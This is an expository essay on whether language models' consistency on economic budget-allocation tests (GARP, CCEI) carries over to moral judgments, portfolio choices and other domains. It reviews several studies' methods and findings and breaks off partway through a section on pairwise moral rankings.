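# Does consistency on money-allocation tests carry over to language models' moral choices, resource use and tool use?

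## How choice consistency is tested, and three things that can carry over to another domain

In economics, a chooser is consistent when a single ranking of the options could explain all its choices. Researchers now test the consistency of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with methods that economists first designed for people. The usual test is a budget task, in which the model divides a fixed income between goods, assets or people at stated prices, then does it again at different prices. Models often do very well on it. It is not known whether a model that divides money consistently also chooses consistently when it weighs harm to one person against harm to another, manages a stock of supplies over several weeks, or buys a product through an online tool. No published study appears to have given the same models the same consistency test in all of these settings,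 so comparing the settings means relying on separate experiments.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

The tests are based on revealed preference, an approach that the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Economists infer people's preferences from what they bought and what else they could have afforded, rather than asking them what they like. Suppose a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more (a bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good). This reveals that the shopper likes A at least as much as B. If B costs less, the shopper strictly prefers A, because they could have bought B and something extra but didn't. These comparisons can be chained. If the shopper buys A when B is affordable, and buys B when C is affordable, then A ranks at least as high as C, even if A and C were never on offer together.

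The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictory chains of preferences. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A must not have been strictly cheaper than B when the shopper chose B. In symbols, p_t denotes the prices in round t, x_t the bundle bought in that round, and p·x the cost of bundle x at prices p. The bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. GARP requires that whenever x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, directly or through a chain, p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

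Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this one condition is enough. By his theorem, a finite set of budget choices fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. A utility function gives every bundle a number, higher for better, and "well-behaved" here means that the number changes smoothly, without jumps, and goes up whenever the bundle gains some of any good. The function can be built explicitly. For each round t, one looks for a utility level u_t and a positive weight λ_t (roughly, the value of one more unit of money in that round) such that, for every pair of rounds,

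u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

If the data satisfy GARP, such numbers u_t and λ_t exist, and a computer can find them by solving a system of linear inequalities. We can then define the utility of any bundle x as the lowest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) across the rounds. Under this utility function, every observed purchase was the best the budget allowed.

A pass leaves much open, including which utility function the chooser has. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate and train language models, but notes that many different functions can fit the same finite data. An agent passes if it always spends half its money on each good, if it buys only whichever good is cheaper, or if it puts everything into the first good regardless of price. A model that ignored prices and always picked the first item listed would produce that last pattern too,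 provided the list order never changed. This is a practical concern, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of models that had to state their choice in a single token (a word or a piece of one), found a clear distinction between coherence about economic content and indifference to features that should not matter economically.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that the objective is a good one. Andrews writes that a model could satisfy every axiom and have terrible aims. Finally, Afriat's theorem covers only the choices in the data. A model that passes on fifty budgets may choose inconsistently on the fifty-first, and the theorem does not link how a model divides money between two assets to how it makes decisions about patients or suppliers.

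### A violation with two budgets

The smallest possible violation needs two goods and two rounds.

| Round | Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In round 1, the agent pays 10 for (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) for 8, so it strictly prefers (2, 4). In round 2, it pays 10 for (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) for 8, so it strictly prefers (4, 2). No single ranking can include both preferences. The agent's choices conflict because it buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

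GARP tests only whether choices are consistent, and researchers usually want to know how consistent they are. The standard measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1. It is the largest share of each budget that researchers can count without producing a GARP violation. In the example, counting 90% of each budget gives the agent 9 to spend in each round. The other bundle costs 8, so it is still strictly affordable both times and the violation remains. At 80%, the agent has 8 to spend, exactly the price of the other bundle, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. Any share above 80% produces a violation, so the CCEI is 0.8.

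Purchases with the same score can waste different shares of the money. In the example, which scores 0.8, the agent could have saved 20% by buying each bundle in the other round, paying 16 instead of 20 for the same two bundles. The saving matches the score's shortfall from 1 only because the example's numbers are symmetrical. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a pair of purchases that also scores 0.8, but where the same swap saves 35%.

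Polisson and Quah (2024) give the defensible, narrower reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If an agent has a CCEI of 0.8, then under any well-behaved utility function, there is at least one round in which it could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less. A larger saving isn't guaranteed, because for any figure above 20% there is some such function under which no round allowed a saving that large. In the example, that function is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. Both bundles have a utility of 8, and in neither round could the agent have reached 8 for less than 8 units of money.

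The CCEI can give a perfect score of 1 to choices that violate GARP, which matters for tests that use round numbers. If the round 1 prices are changed to (1, 1) and everything else stays the same, both bundles cost 6 in that round. Buying (2, 4) then shows only a weak preference for it, while round 2 still shows a strict preference for (4, 2), so GARP fails. But even the smallest cut to the budgets makes (4, 2) unaffordable in round 1, which removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range solves the problem, because exact ties then have probability zero. Another solution is to use the money pump index, which measures how much an adversary could in principle extract from the inconsistent choices and is positive whenever GARP fails.

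### Test power

A good score means little if the test was easy to pass. A test's power is how likely it is to catch a chooser who picks at random or by an inconsistent rule. The two-budget example has very little power. Suppose an agent has no preferences and picks a point at random along each budget line. It violates GARP only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of good 1 in round 1 and less than 3⅓ units of good 2 in round 2. Each of those has a one-in-three chance, so the agent violates GARP one time in nine and gets a perfect score the other eight.

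More budgets give a test more power to detect random choice. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) calculates this power for two experiments on people. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner. Simulated random choosers violated GARP 75% of the time on those budgets, compared with 9% of the actual subjects. In the other, subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and the figures were 91% and 44%. The random choosers' CCEI scores still looked fairly high, averaging 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second. Andrews cites averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. These are well above the random averages, but the proper comparison is always with random choices on the same budgets.

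Power also depends on where the chooser tends to choose. If the budget lines never cross, no set of choices can violate GARP. If they cross far from the bundles people pick, violations are possible but will rarely occur. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also simulate choosers by shuffling real subjects' choices. With two budgets, random points on the lines produce a violation about 12% of the time, while shuffled real choices can produce one 25% of the time or never, depending on where the subjects clustered. Language models may well cluster too. A model that always stays close to an even split needs to be tested on budgets that cross near that split, because otherwise passing is not evidence that it chooses consistently.

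Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how much data a test of rationality needs. If a shopper makes ten grocery trips at ten sets of prices with no violations, they would not yet call the shopper rational, because many irrational rules could go undetected over ten trips. They prove that enough randomly drawn budgets will detect any rule that departs from rationality by a given amount, as long as the rule responds smoothly to prices, but they warn that the number of budgets required depends on quantities that are hard to know in practice. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead start by assuming that behaviour is random, and reject that assumption only if the choices are orderly enough.

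This matters for comparisons between domains, because the tests are rarely the same. Many moral questions and tool choices have no prices, so researchers usually check transitivity instead, which means that a model that picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Random choices fail that check on one triple in four. A CCEI of 0.95 on budgets and a 5% rate of cycles on triples measure different things, and the two tests differ in power. A model could therefore look less consistent in a second domain simply because the test there detects inconsistency more easily.

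### What it means for consistency to carry over

"The consistency transfers" can be a claim about internal consistency, about shared preferences, or about prediction.

Internal consistency is the least demanding of the three. It requires only that the model's choices in the new domain also pass GARP, transitivity or whatever test fits. A model that divides a portfolio without violations would then also rank five medical charities, in whatever order it likes, without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Shared preferences require the model to want the same things in both domains. This can be checked by comparing exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome the model gives up for one unit of another. If a model will give up 2 dollars of its own payoff so that a partner gets 1 dollar on a budget task, it should accept the same rate when it divides the proceeds of a negotiation. Prediction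 requires that an outsider can use the measurement from one domain to forecast behavior in the other. A model that is cautious on budgets for lotteries should keep more cash in reserve than a less cautious model when each runs a simulated shop.

Consistency can easily carry over to another domain when preferences do not. Echenique describes a consumer with two selves, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who take turns doing the shopping. In a two-good version, one self spends 10% of the budget on good 1 and 90% on good 2, and the other does the reverse. Each self satisfies GARP at any prices, because fixed budget shares maximize a textbook utility function. But their pooled purchases can violate GARP. With an income of 1, suppose the first self buys (0.3, 0.9) at prices (1/3, 1) and the second buys (1.8, 0.2) at prices (1/2, 1/2). Each could have bought the other's bundle for less, and the pooled CCEI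 is 0.8. If the two selves were one model in two domains, the model would be perfectly consistent within each domain but have nearly opposite preferences across them.

The pooled score is a poor measure of how much preferences differ between the two domains. In Echenique's example, a consumer who acts on a second set of preferences once in ten rounds gets the same score, 0.8, as one who switches every round. Pooling also works only when the same goods appear in both domains, and often they don't.

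Such a split isn't obviously a fault. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, and he doubts that a model's probability judgments need to agree across roles. The same doubt applies to purchases. A model that buys for both a hospital and a discount shop should trade price against reliability at a different rate for each. The difference is a problem if the person delegating expected the rates to be the same, or if something irrelevant to the job caused it.

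*Linking Social and Personal Preferences* (Zame, Tungodden and colleagues, 2026) tested people's consistency within each kind of choice separately from their consistency across kinds. Subjects made risky choices for themselves, riskless choices that affected others, and risky choices that affected others. They were generally consistent within each kind, with frequent small errors. Testing consistency across the three kinds also required a theory of when preferences in one should constrain preferences in another.

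A model's preferences can also match on average across two domains even though its choices are consistent in only one. If the preferences matched in every choice, consistency would carry over too, but in practice researchers compare averages or fitted rates, which hide variation between individual choices. Suppose a model always values one unit of X at 2 units of Y in the first domain, but does so only on average in the second. There, it might give up 2.5 units of Y for one unit of X, then trade that unit back for 1.5 units of Y. It would end up with the same amount of X as before and one unit less of Y. The average rate might still support some predictions, such as that the model will usually give up more Y for a unit of X than a model whose rate is around 1.

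Choices in one domain can also help predict choices in another when people's preferences differ between the two. *How general are risk preferences?* tests whether employees who bear more risk than their peers in one area also do so in others, using their choices about retirement savings and five kinds of workplace insurance. The insurance choices had a substantial common component, and a person's choices about some kinds of insurance helped predict their choice about another. This can hold even if everyone is far more cautious about health than about disability, because only the ranking of people by how much risk they bear has to persist.

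*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, which were given personas with set priorities and played several strategic games. Preferences inferred from one game correlated with those inferred from another nearly as strongly as the persona's instructions did. Preferences that the researchers elicited, rather than inferred from play, generally matched less well. So how well measured preferences predict behaviour in a new setting may depend on how they were measured, and questionnaires may predict it less well than play does.

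The opposite case is a model whose preferences are orderly and stable but do not show up in what it does. It may rank outcomes without cycles and at the same exchange rates, both in a survey and mid-task, yet work no harder when its top-ranked outcome depends on the quality of its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) directly tests whether preferences affect effort, on the view that researchers should not assume they do. The model may only be following its instructions, or it may lack the skill to do better. In either case, its ranking could pass every consistency test and still be useless for predicting its behavior.

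## Money budgets: the result that language models pass

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* as the first study of whether GPT is economically rational. They gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and it scored higher for rationality than people did on the same tasks. Its scores fell sharply when the researchers reworded the same budgets. Later studies find that other models also make orderly choices about money but react to details of presentation that have no economic meaning.

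### The 2023 experiment

In each round, the model had 100 points to divide between two commodities at randomly generated prices. Twenty-five rounds made one run, and each run received one CCEI score. The researchers changed the commodities to cover four domains. For risk, they were two securities that paid off in different outcomes. For time, they were a payment today and a payment a month later. In the social domain, they were a payment to the decision maker and a payment to a randomly matched stranger, and in the food domain they were meat and tomatoes. Each domain had 100 runs, for 10,000 decisions in all.

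The researchers prompted the model to act as a human decision maker and come up with the solutions it liked most. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, randomly assigning each person to the original version or one of two altered versions.

| Domain | Model's runs with no GARP violation | Model's average CCEI | People's average CCEI | Model's CCEI, prices reworded | Model's CCEI, 11 listed options |
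|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also did well, so the model's lead over them was only 0.012 to 0.036. The lead was larger over people in earlier experiments, whose average CCEI was 0.918.

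The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on the same budgets. The model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, so it did not pass by always spending everything on the same good. The rank correlations between relative price and relative quantity were between −0.95 and −0.99 in the four domains (−1 would be a perfect response), compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people.

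Chen and colleagues then estimated what the model preferred. In the social and food domains they fitted the utility function

U = (α x_A^ρ + (1 − α) x_B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where x_A and x_B are the amounts of the two goods, α is the weight on the first good, and ρ measures how strongly the chooser shifts towards whichever good is cheaper. For risk and time they used a closely related form with the same two parameters. When they pooled all the answers in a domain, people's preferences depended on what was at stake. Their α was 0.513 for money today against money later and 0.735 for their own payment against a stranger's, and their ρ ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. The model's estimates barely moved. Its α was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and its ρ between 0.466 and 0.520.

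In other words, the model traded off two securities, two dates, two people and two foods in nearly the same way. The estimates are also close to 0.5 for both α and ρ. At exactly 0.5, the best choice is simply to split the points in proportion to the number of units that one point buys of each good. If a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, two-thirds of the points go to A. The prompt displayed both numbers in each round, in the form "1 point = X units". A program that split its points in proportion to those numbers would get a perfect CCEI and roughly the model's estimated preferences, whether the goods were tomatoes or a stranger's income. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 worked this way, but they weaken the case that its consistency carried over across four kinds of decision, because all four may have been the same arithmetic exercise with different labels.

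### The same budgets in other words

In the first altered version, the researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit". This doesn't change which bundles are affordable, since one point buying half a unit is the same as two points buying one unit. The average CCEI still fell by about 0.1 in three domains and by 0.3 in the social domain, where 88% of runs scored below 0.9. The social average of 0.698 is below that of Andreoni and colleagues' random choosers, but the comparison is rough because their budgets were different.

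The model's response to prices also mostly disappeared. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity weakened to −0.053 for risk and −0.116 for time. In the social domain it turned positive, at 0.267, so the model tended to give relatively more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. The correlation remained most negative for food, at −0.499.

The second altered version kept the original price wording but listed 11 points along the budget line and asked the model to choose one. Scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. The model still bought less of a good as its price rose, with correlations around −0.5 to −0.6, but it chose the extreme options far more often. People's scores also fell in both altered versions, significantly for risk and time, but by less than the model's.

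Other changes made little difference. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the scores about the same, though at a temperature of 1 nearly 10% of the responses contained no valid answer. Telling the model that it was female, elderly, college-educated or Asian had no effect either.

GPT-3.5's consistency depended far more on how prices were worded than on the subject of the choice. Its average CCEI differed by at most 0.002 across the four domains, but by 0.1 to 0.3 between two ways of writing the same price.

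Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may have chosen the midpoint when the price format was unfamiliar, because texts about dividing things often mention a 50-50 split. Phrases like "all or nothing" may similarly have led it to choose the first or last option on a list. This can't be the whole explanation, because a chooser who always followed one of these habits would pass GARP. The model scored so low that it must have switched between such habits from round to round, or departed from them for reasons unrelated to price. The researchers did not estimate preferences for the altered versions, because the choices no longer clearly fitted any utility function.

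### Newer models and longer lists

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who included two members of the 2023 team, partially replicated the earlier study in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They ran the risk and social tasks on two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model again did 100 runs of 25 rounds in each domain.

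The large models were almost perfectly consistent, with average CCEI scores between 0.994 and 1.000. Llama scored 0.953 on risk and 0.968 on the social task, and Qwen scored 0.980 and 0.994. On risk, Llama did significantly worse than the people in the 2023 experiment, so not every language model outperforms human subjects.

Wang and colleagues also tested a list of 21 options in steps of five points. The list had no significant effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek, but Llama's scores fell to 0.853 on risk and 0.936 on the social task, and Qwen's fell to 0.902 and 0.916. The small models scored even lower when all 25 rounds came in a single prompt instead of one at a time. Llama scored 0.841 on risk and 0.756 on the social task, and Qwen scored 0.739 and 0.889, while the large models stayed at 0.999 or above. Qwen's score also fell when the hypothetical stakes were higher, for no obvious reason.

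This is good evidence that larger and later models have overcome the problem with lists. It is not evidence about reworded prices, which produced the lowest score in 2023, because the replication mainly varied the model's assigned persona, the dialogue format and the answer format. In the runs that produced the high scores, the model could also see its earlier answers, because each new question came with the preceding conversation attached. The scores therefore show consistency within a conversation. A company that sends a model a thousand separate purchasing requests needs consistency between conversations, which is a harder test.

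### Whether an expert role makes choices less consistent

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reports that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, failed a two-good budget task badly when given a specialist role. System instructions made the model a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no specialty. Its average CCEI was 0.127 as the biotechnology expert and 0.298 as the economist, compared with 0.916 as the basic agent. Wen concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality, and Andrews cites the result as evidence that assigned roles substantially reduce GARP compliance.

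The study's numbers are hard to accept. It counts 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert, 100 for the economist and 99 for the basic agent, with 100 runs each. If these are counts of runs, the biotechnology expert had 12 runs without a violation, each with a CCEI of 1. Those 12 runs alone contribute 0.12 to the average, so the other 88 must average below 0.01. To score 0.01, a chooser would have to do something like spend everything on the more expensive good when it costs a hundred times as much as the other, then do the same with the prices reversed. Malformed or misread answers seem a likelier cause than an expert's priorities. The basic agent's 99 violations also mean that the inconsistency was there before anyone assigned a specialty. The study also says that Chen and colleagues found a CCEI of 0.873 for GPT, but all four of their baseline averages were at least 0.997.

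Wang and colleagues tested the same idea more thoroughly. They assigned their four models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, and for occupations they added a description of the job's tasks. None of 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI, although the same kinds of persona often changed what the models chose in one-off games. On present evidence, a role can alter a model's preferences without making its budget choices less consistent.

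### Choosing between portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on a different kind of task. Each question describes two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the model must answer with a single letter. The model doesn't divide a budget, so GARP and the CCEI don't apply. Each question is asked in a fresh session, without the model's earlier answers.

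The models did very well on the economic content. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models put more probability on it every time. Transitivity was also high. The study scored only triples in which the first two answers already formed a chain, so a model answering at random would get the third comparison right half the time. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 in the study's results table, though the accompanying text gives the lowest score as 0.957.

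The models were strongly influenced by features that should not matter. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, a neutral chooser would pick each half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means an even split and 0 means that one letter gets all the probability. This bias towards a position is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice between two portfolios of nearly equal value.

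Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the first two also changed how the models compared those two, although it should not have changed the odds between them. The index for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they shift by a factor of three. GPT-4o scored 0.301, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.920, the best of the twelve models. The models usually still ranked the original two portfolios in the same order and only the strength of the preference changed, so the effect changes choices mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

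The high transitivity scores depend on a correction for position. The researchers asked each question twice with the letters swapped and averaged out the effect of position before scoring the answers. A user who asks only once gets an answer that reflects position as well as preference. The single-letter format may also make models look worse than they would if they could reason first. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the axioms behind expected utility, but substantially fewer in models that generated additional reasoning text.

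The study also shows that consistency reveals little about which portfolio a model will pick. It fits the utility function V = μ − βR to each model's choices, where μ is the expected return, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. With this utility function, a model with a β of about 0.0054 would be indifferent between a safe portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15% and a risky one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The estimates therefore imply that Qwen would take the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one, even though both have transitivity scores above 0.95.

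Developers can also set a model's risk preference deliberately. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B towards two target values of β, one almost neutral to risk and one more cautious, and report that its later choices matched the targets closely. Fairly narrow training can therefore produce a consistent attitude to risk.

### When new wording changes the preference

Rewording a task can also change a model's preferences while leaving its choices orderly. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied games in which a model divides money between itself and someone else. Most models favored equal splits. The researchers estimated how much utility a model loses when it gets less or more than the other party, and found a stronger aversion to inequality than in similar experiments with people. But when they masked the task's social context,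 the models moved towards keeping more for themselves. Control vectors, which are learned adjustments to a model's internal activity, had a similar effect. Personas changed the choices less.

If a model splits money evenly when the prompt mentions another person and maximizes its own payoff when the prompt hides that person, it may well be consistent under each description, and a budget test that used only one of them would miss the shift. Whether the shift is a fault depends on what information was hidden. A chooser who cares about other people has good reason to act differently when no other person is visible. GPT-3.5's response to reworded prices can't be defended this way, because the two wordings contained the same information.

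Cook and colleagues also tested the models on a standard economic model of job search, in which a worker receives wage offers over time and must accept one or keep looking. The pattern of acceptances reveals how heavily the worker discounts the future. The researchers could recover discount rates for the models, but some responses did not fit any stable preference, and attempts to steer the models worked less reliably than in the simple games. The decisions were still about money, but each one now depended on what might come later, and that alone made the models' preferences less orderly.

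### What a high score establishes

A CCEI near 1 over 25 budgets is strong evidence against random choice. It also shows that a single utility function accounts for nearly all of the model's choices for the budgets and wording in the test. Someone who plans to give the model more budgets in the same format could use the fitted function to make a reasonable first forecast of its answers.

Andrews cautions that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets. He accepts that their test was powerful enough for their purposes, but expects richer settings to be more demanding. He also notes that researchers can collect far more data from a language model than from a person. The restriction to two goods matters for comparisons with other domains. With two goods, any inconsistent chain of choices includes two rounds that directly contradict each other, so a chooser who avoids direct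 contradictions is also transitive. With three or more goods, choices can form a cycle even if no two rounds conflict. Tests of moral judgments and tool choices often check for such cycles, but the two-good tasks can almost never reveal one separately from a direct contradiction.

Andrews recommends making wording part of the test by describing each budget in several ways and scoring all the answers together. Contradictions between answers to different descriptions then count as violations. Adding answers to a set can lower its CCEI but never raise it, so a model's combined score can't be higher than its score on its worst wording. GPT-3.5's average in the social domain would be at most 0.698, however close to 1 its average was on the original wording.

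## Moral choices: constrained survey answers and pairwise judgments

Researchers have tested the consistency of moral choices either by attaching artificial prices to survey answers or by checking, without prices, whether a model's judgments about pairs of wrongs form a ranking. Models look much less consistent on these tests than on money-allocation tests. Some of the difference comes from the tests themselves, but the models' answers also depend on features with no moral content, such as which option comes first.

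### A survey with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, built the closest moral counterpart to a budget task. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. The statements were that it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm to someone
- let machines make morally significant decisions without human intervention if they are more efficient
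- use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly
- accept some risk of harm to a few people if this will save many lives
- restrict individual autonomy if this improves overall welfare.

Each model first answered freely. It then went through 160 rounds in which it had to choose a complete set of five answers that satisfied a linear constraint. In one round, for example, the constraint was

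2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

where q₁ is the answer to the first statement, q₂ the answer to the second, and so on. The 2 acts as a price: one more point of agreement with withholding the truth costs two points of agreement with the other statements. In other rounds, the higher price fell on a different statement.

A shopper always wants more of each good, but a survey respondent's ideal answer may lie anywhere on the agreement scale. Seror therefore varied which end of the scale each answer is measured from in the constraint. If every answer is measured down from 5, the model has a limited amount of disagreement, rather than agreement, to distribute across the statements. Each of the five statements can be measured from either end, which gives 32 combinations, and five rounds for each combination make 160 rounds.

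The test works only if the constraint keeps the model from giving its ideal answers. The model should then get as close to the ideal as it can, and any set of answers that would have used less of the budget counts as one it rejected. Seror used the model's unconstrained answer as a guide to its ideal. Whenever a constraint still allowed that answer, Seror counted from the opposite ends of the scales for that round.

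Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, explains why a test of this kind needs an assumption about direction. If preferences can peak anywhere and nothing else restricts them, any possible data could come from a respondent who is indifferent between all answers, so nobody can fail. Failure is possible only if the test requires each choice to lean towards the ideal. A free answer that misrepresents the ideal could therefore make a consistent model look inconsistent.

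The method can detect orderly preferences in people. Seror gave 469 French respondents two questions about policy priorities under 19 constraints. On average, a single ideal answer could explain 82% of a respondent's choices.

The models' version was harder because it had five questions and offered only some of the valid answers. Language models often make arithmetic mistakes, so Seror had them choose from sets of answers that already met the constraint. Each prompt listed 100 of these sets, which a program had picked at random, and the model replied with an option number. Each constraint allows 521 whole-number sets, so the one a model would have chosen from the full list was missing about four times in five.

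Seror calculated a CCEI for each model and compared it with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 50 of the random choosers scored at least as high. The comparison also accounts for the several models that always chose "Option 1". That option was a different random set of answers each time, so always choosing it amounts to choosing at random.

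### Seven passes out of 39

Seror collected the answers in October 2024. Seven models passed at the 5% level, and nine at the 10% level. Two of the seven, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, also passed at the 1% level.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 5% level and about four at the 10% level. The chance of seven or more passes at the 5% level would be about 0.3% if the models' results were independent. They aren't fully independent, because many of the models are versions of one another, but it is still hard to believe that every model made its moral choices at random.

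The result is much weaker evidence about any single model. One or two of the seven passes may well be luck, and the test can't show which. Entries with closely related names also got different results. One GPT-4 preview (gpt-4-0125-preview) passed, while about 16% of the random choosers for another (gpt-4-turbo-preview) matched or beat it. One entry for Mixtral 8x22B passed narrowly, and another did no better than a typical random chooser. Anyone who wanted to rely on one of these models to be morally consistent would need to see it pass again on new lists.

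Seror emphasizes that every provider in the study had at least one model that passed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some providers had many models in the study. The results list eleven models under Llama, including some from other developers, and at least one of eleven random choosers would pass 43% of the time.

Five models also scored lower than more than 95% of their random choosers, when we would again expect about two. A model that does this badly probably isn't choosing at random either. It may have followed some habit that led it into contradictions, or its free answer may have pointed the test in the wrong direction. So a model can depart from random choice without having stable preferences.

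The seven models that passed scored low, from 0.333 to 0.417, while typical random choosers scored about 0.3. Seror argues that these scores probably understate the models' consistency, because a model's preferred answer was often not on the list. This is reasonable, and it is one reason not to compare the scores directly with the 0.99 that models reach on money budgets. But the random choosers faced the same incomplete lists, and most models failed to beat them convincingly. It would help to know how a simulated chooser with a fixed ideal would score on these lists. A score of 0.4 would be poor if that chooser scored 0.9, but quite good if it scored 0.5.

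Seror also estimated what the seven models preferred, using the utility function

u = −½ Σ aₛ(qₛ − bₛ)²,

where bₛ is the ideal answer to statement s and aₛ is the weight on getting close to it. The ideal answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale, and the weights were roughly equal across the five statements. Seror concludes that most models cluster around neutral moral positions. One exception was the GPT-4 preview, which leaned slightly towards withholding the truth and towards risking harm to a few people to save many.

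Random choices would also produce roughly neutral ideals. The constraints treat the two ends of each scale almost symmetrically, so random answers would average close to 2.5. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 0 to all five statements when it could answer freely, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that this model may have censored itself in the free round, and that models in general under-report their agreement with statements about using personal data or restricting autonomy. But the same gap would appear if the free answers were sincere and the later choices were mostly noise. Seror treats these estimates as secondary because none of the models satisfies GARP exactly.

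Seror tested whether the models share moral preferences by pooling 20 rounds from each of the seven and sorting the models into groups whose combined choices were consistent at a CCEI of 0.333. Over 500 repetitions with different rounds, any two models landed in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time. Seror interprets this as a shared core of moral reasoning. However, 0.333 is a lenient threshold, and random choosers would also land in the same group some of the time. Without their rate for comparison, it's hard to tell how much the models have in common.

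The evidence weakly supports the optimistic reading that some models from 2024 had moral preferences stable enough to show through an awkward test, but only for the models as a group. A more skeptical reading is that the test detected a small departure from randomness that reveals little about morality. Seror also warns that a model's survey answers may not carry over to its actions or advice, and that small changes to the prompt could alter those answers, though the study tested neither possibility.

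### Ranking moral violations in pairs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity without prices. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the relevant moral considerations. A model that weighs moral values against one another should be able to rank them. A ranking doesn't prove that the model weighed them, but it is hard to claim that it did without one.

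The researchers used seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity) from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. A one-sentence scene described a violation of each principle. In one block of scenes, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, a man stops his wife from leaving home, and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The model saw two scenes at a time and had to say which was morally worse.

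The researchers used six blocks of seven scenes, ranging from more to less severe. Each block makes 21 pairs, and they presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 judgments for each model. They tested five models between January and April 2026, for a total of 60 sets.

The model had to answer "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before producing one, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the two answers. If "1" had a probability of 0.7 and "2" had 0.3, they recorded a 70% chance that the model would judge the first scene to be worse. This gives a choice probability from a single query, where a study of people would need many repetitions. The method also required the researchers to leave out Claude, because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities, and to switch reasoning off. Switching reasoning off may matter,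 because reasoning improved consistency in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026).

A choice probability is not a clear preference, so the researchers needed to define what a transitive set of probabilities looks like. They used three definitions:

- **Weak utility model:** There is a single ranking of the seven violations, and in every pair the model gives the higher-ranked one a probability of at least one half.
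- **High certainty model:** The same, but the probability must be at least 0.9 in every pair.
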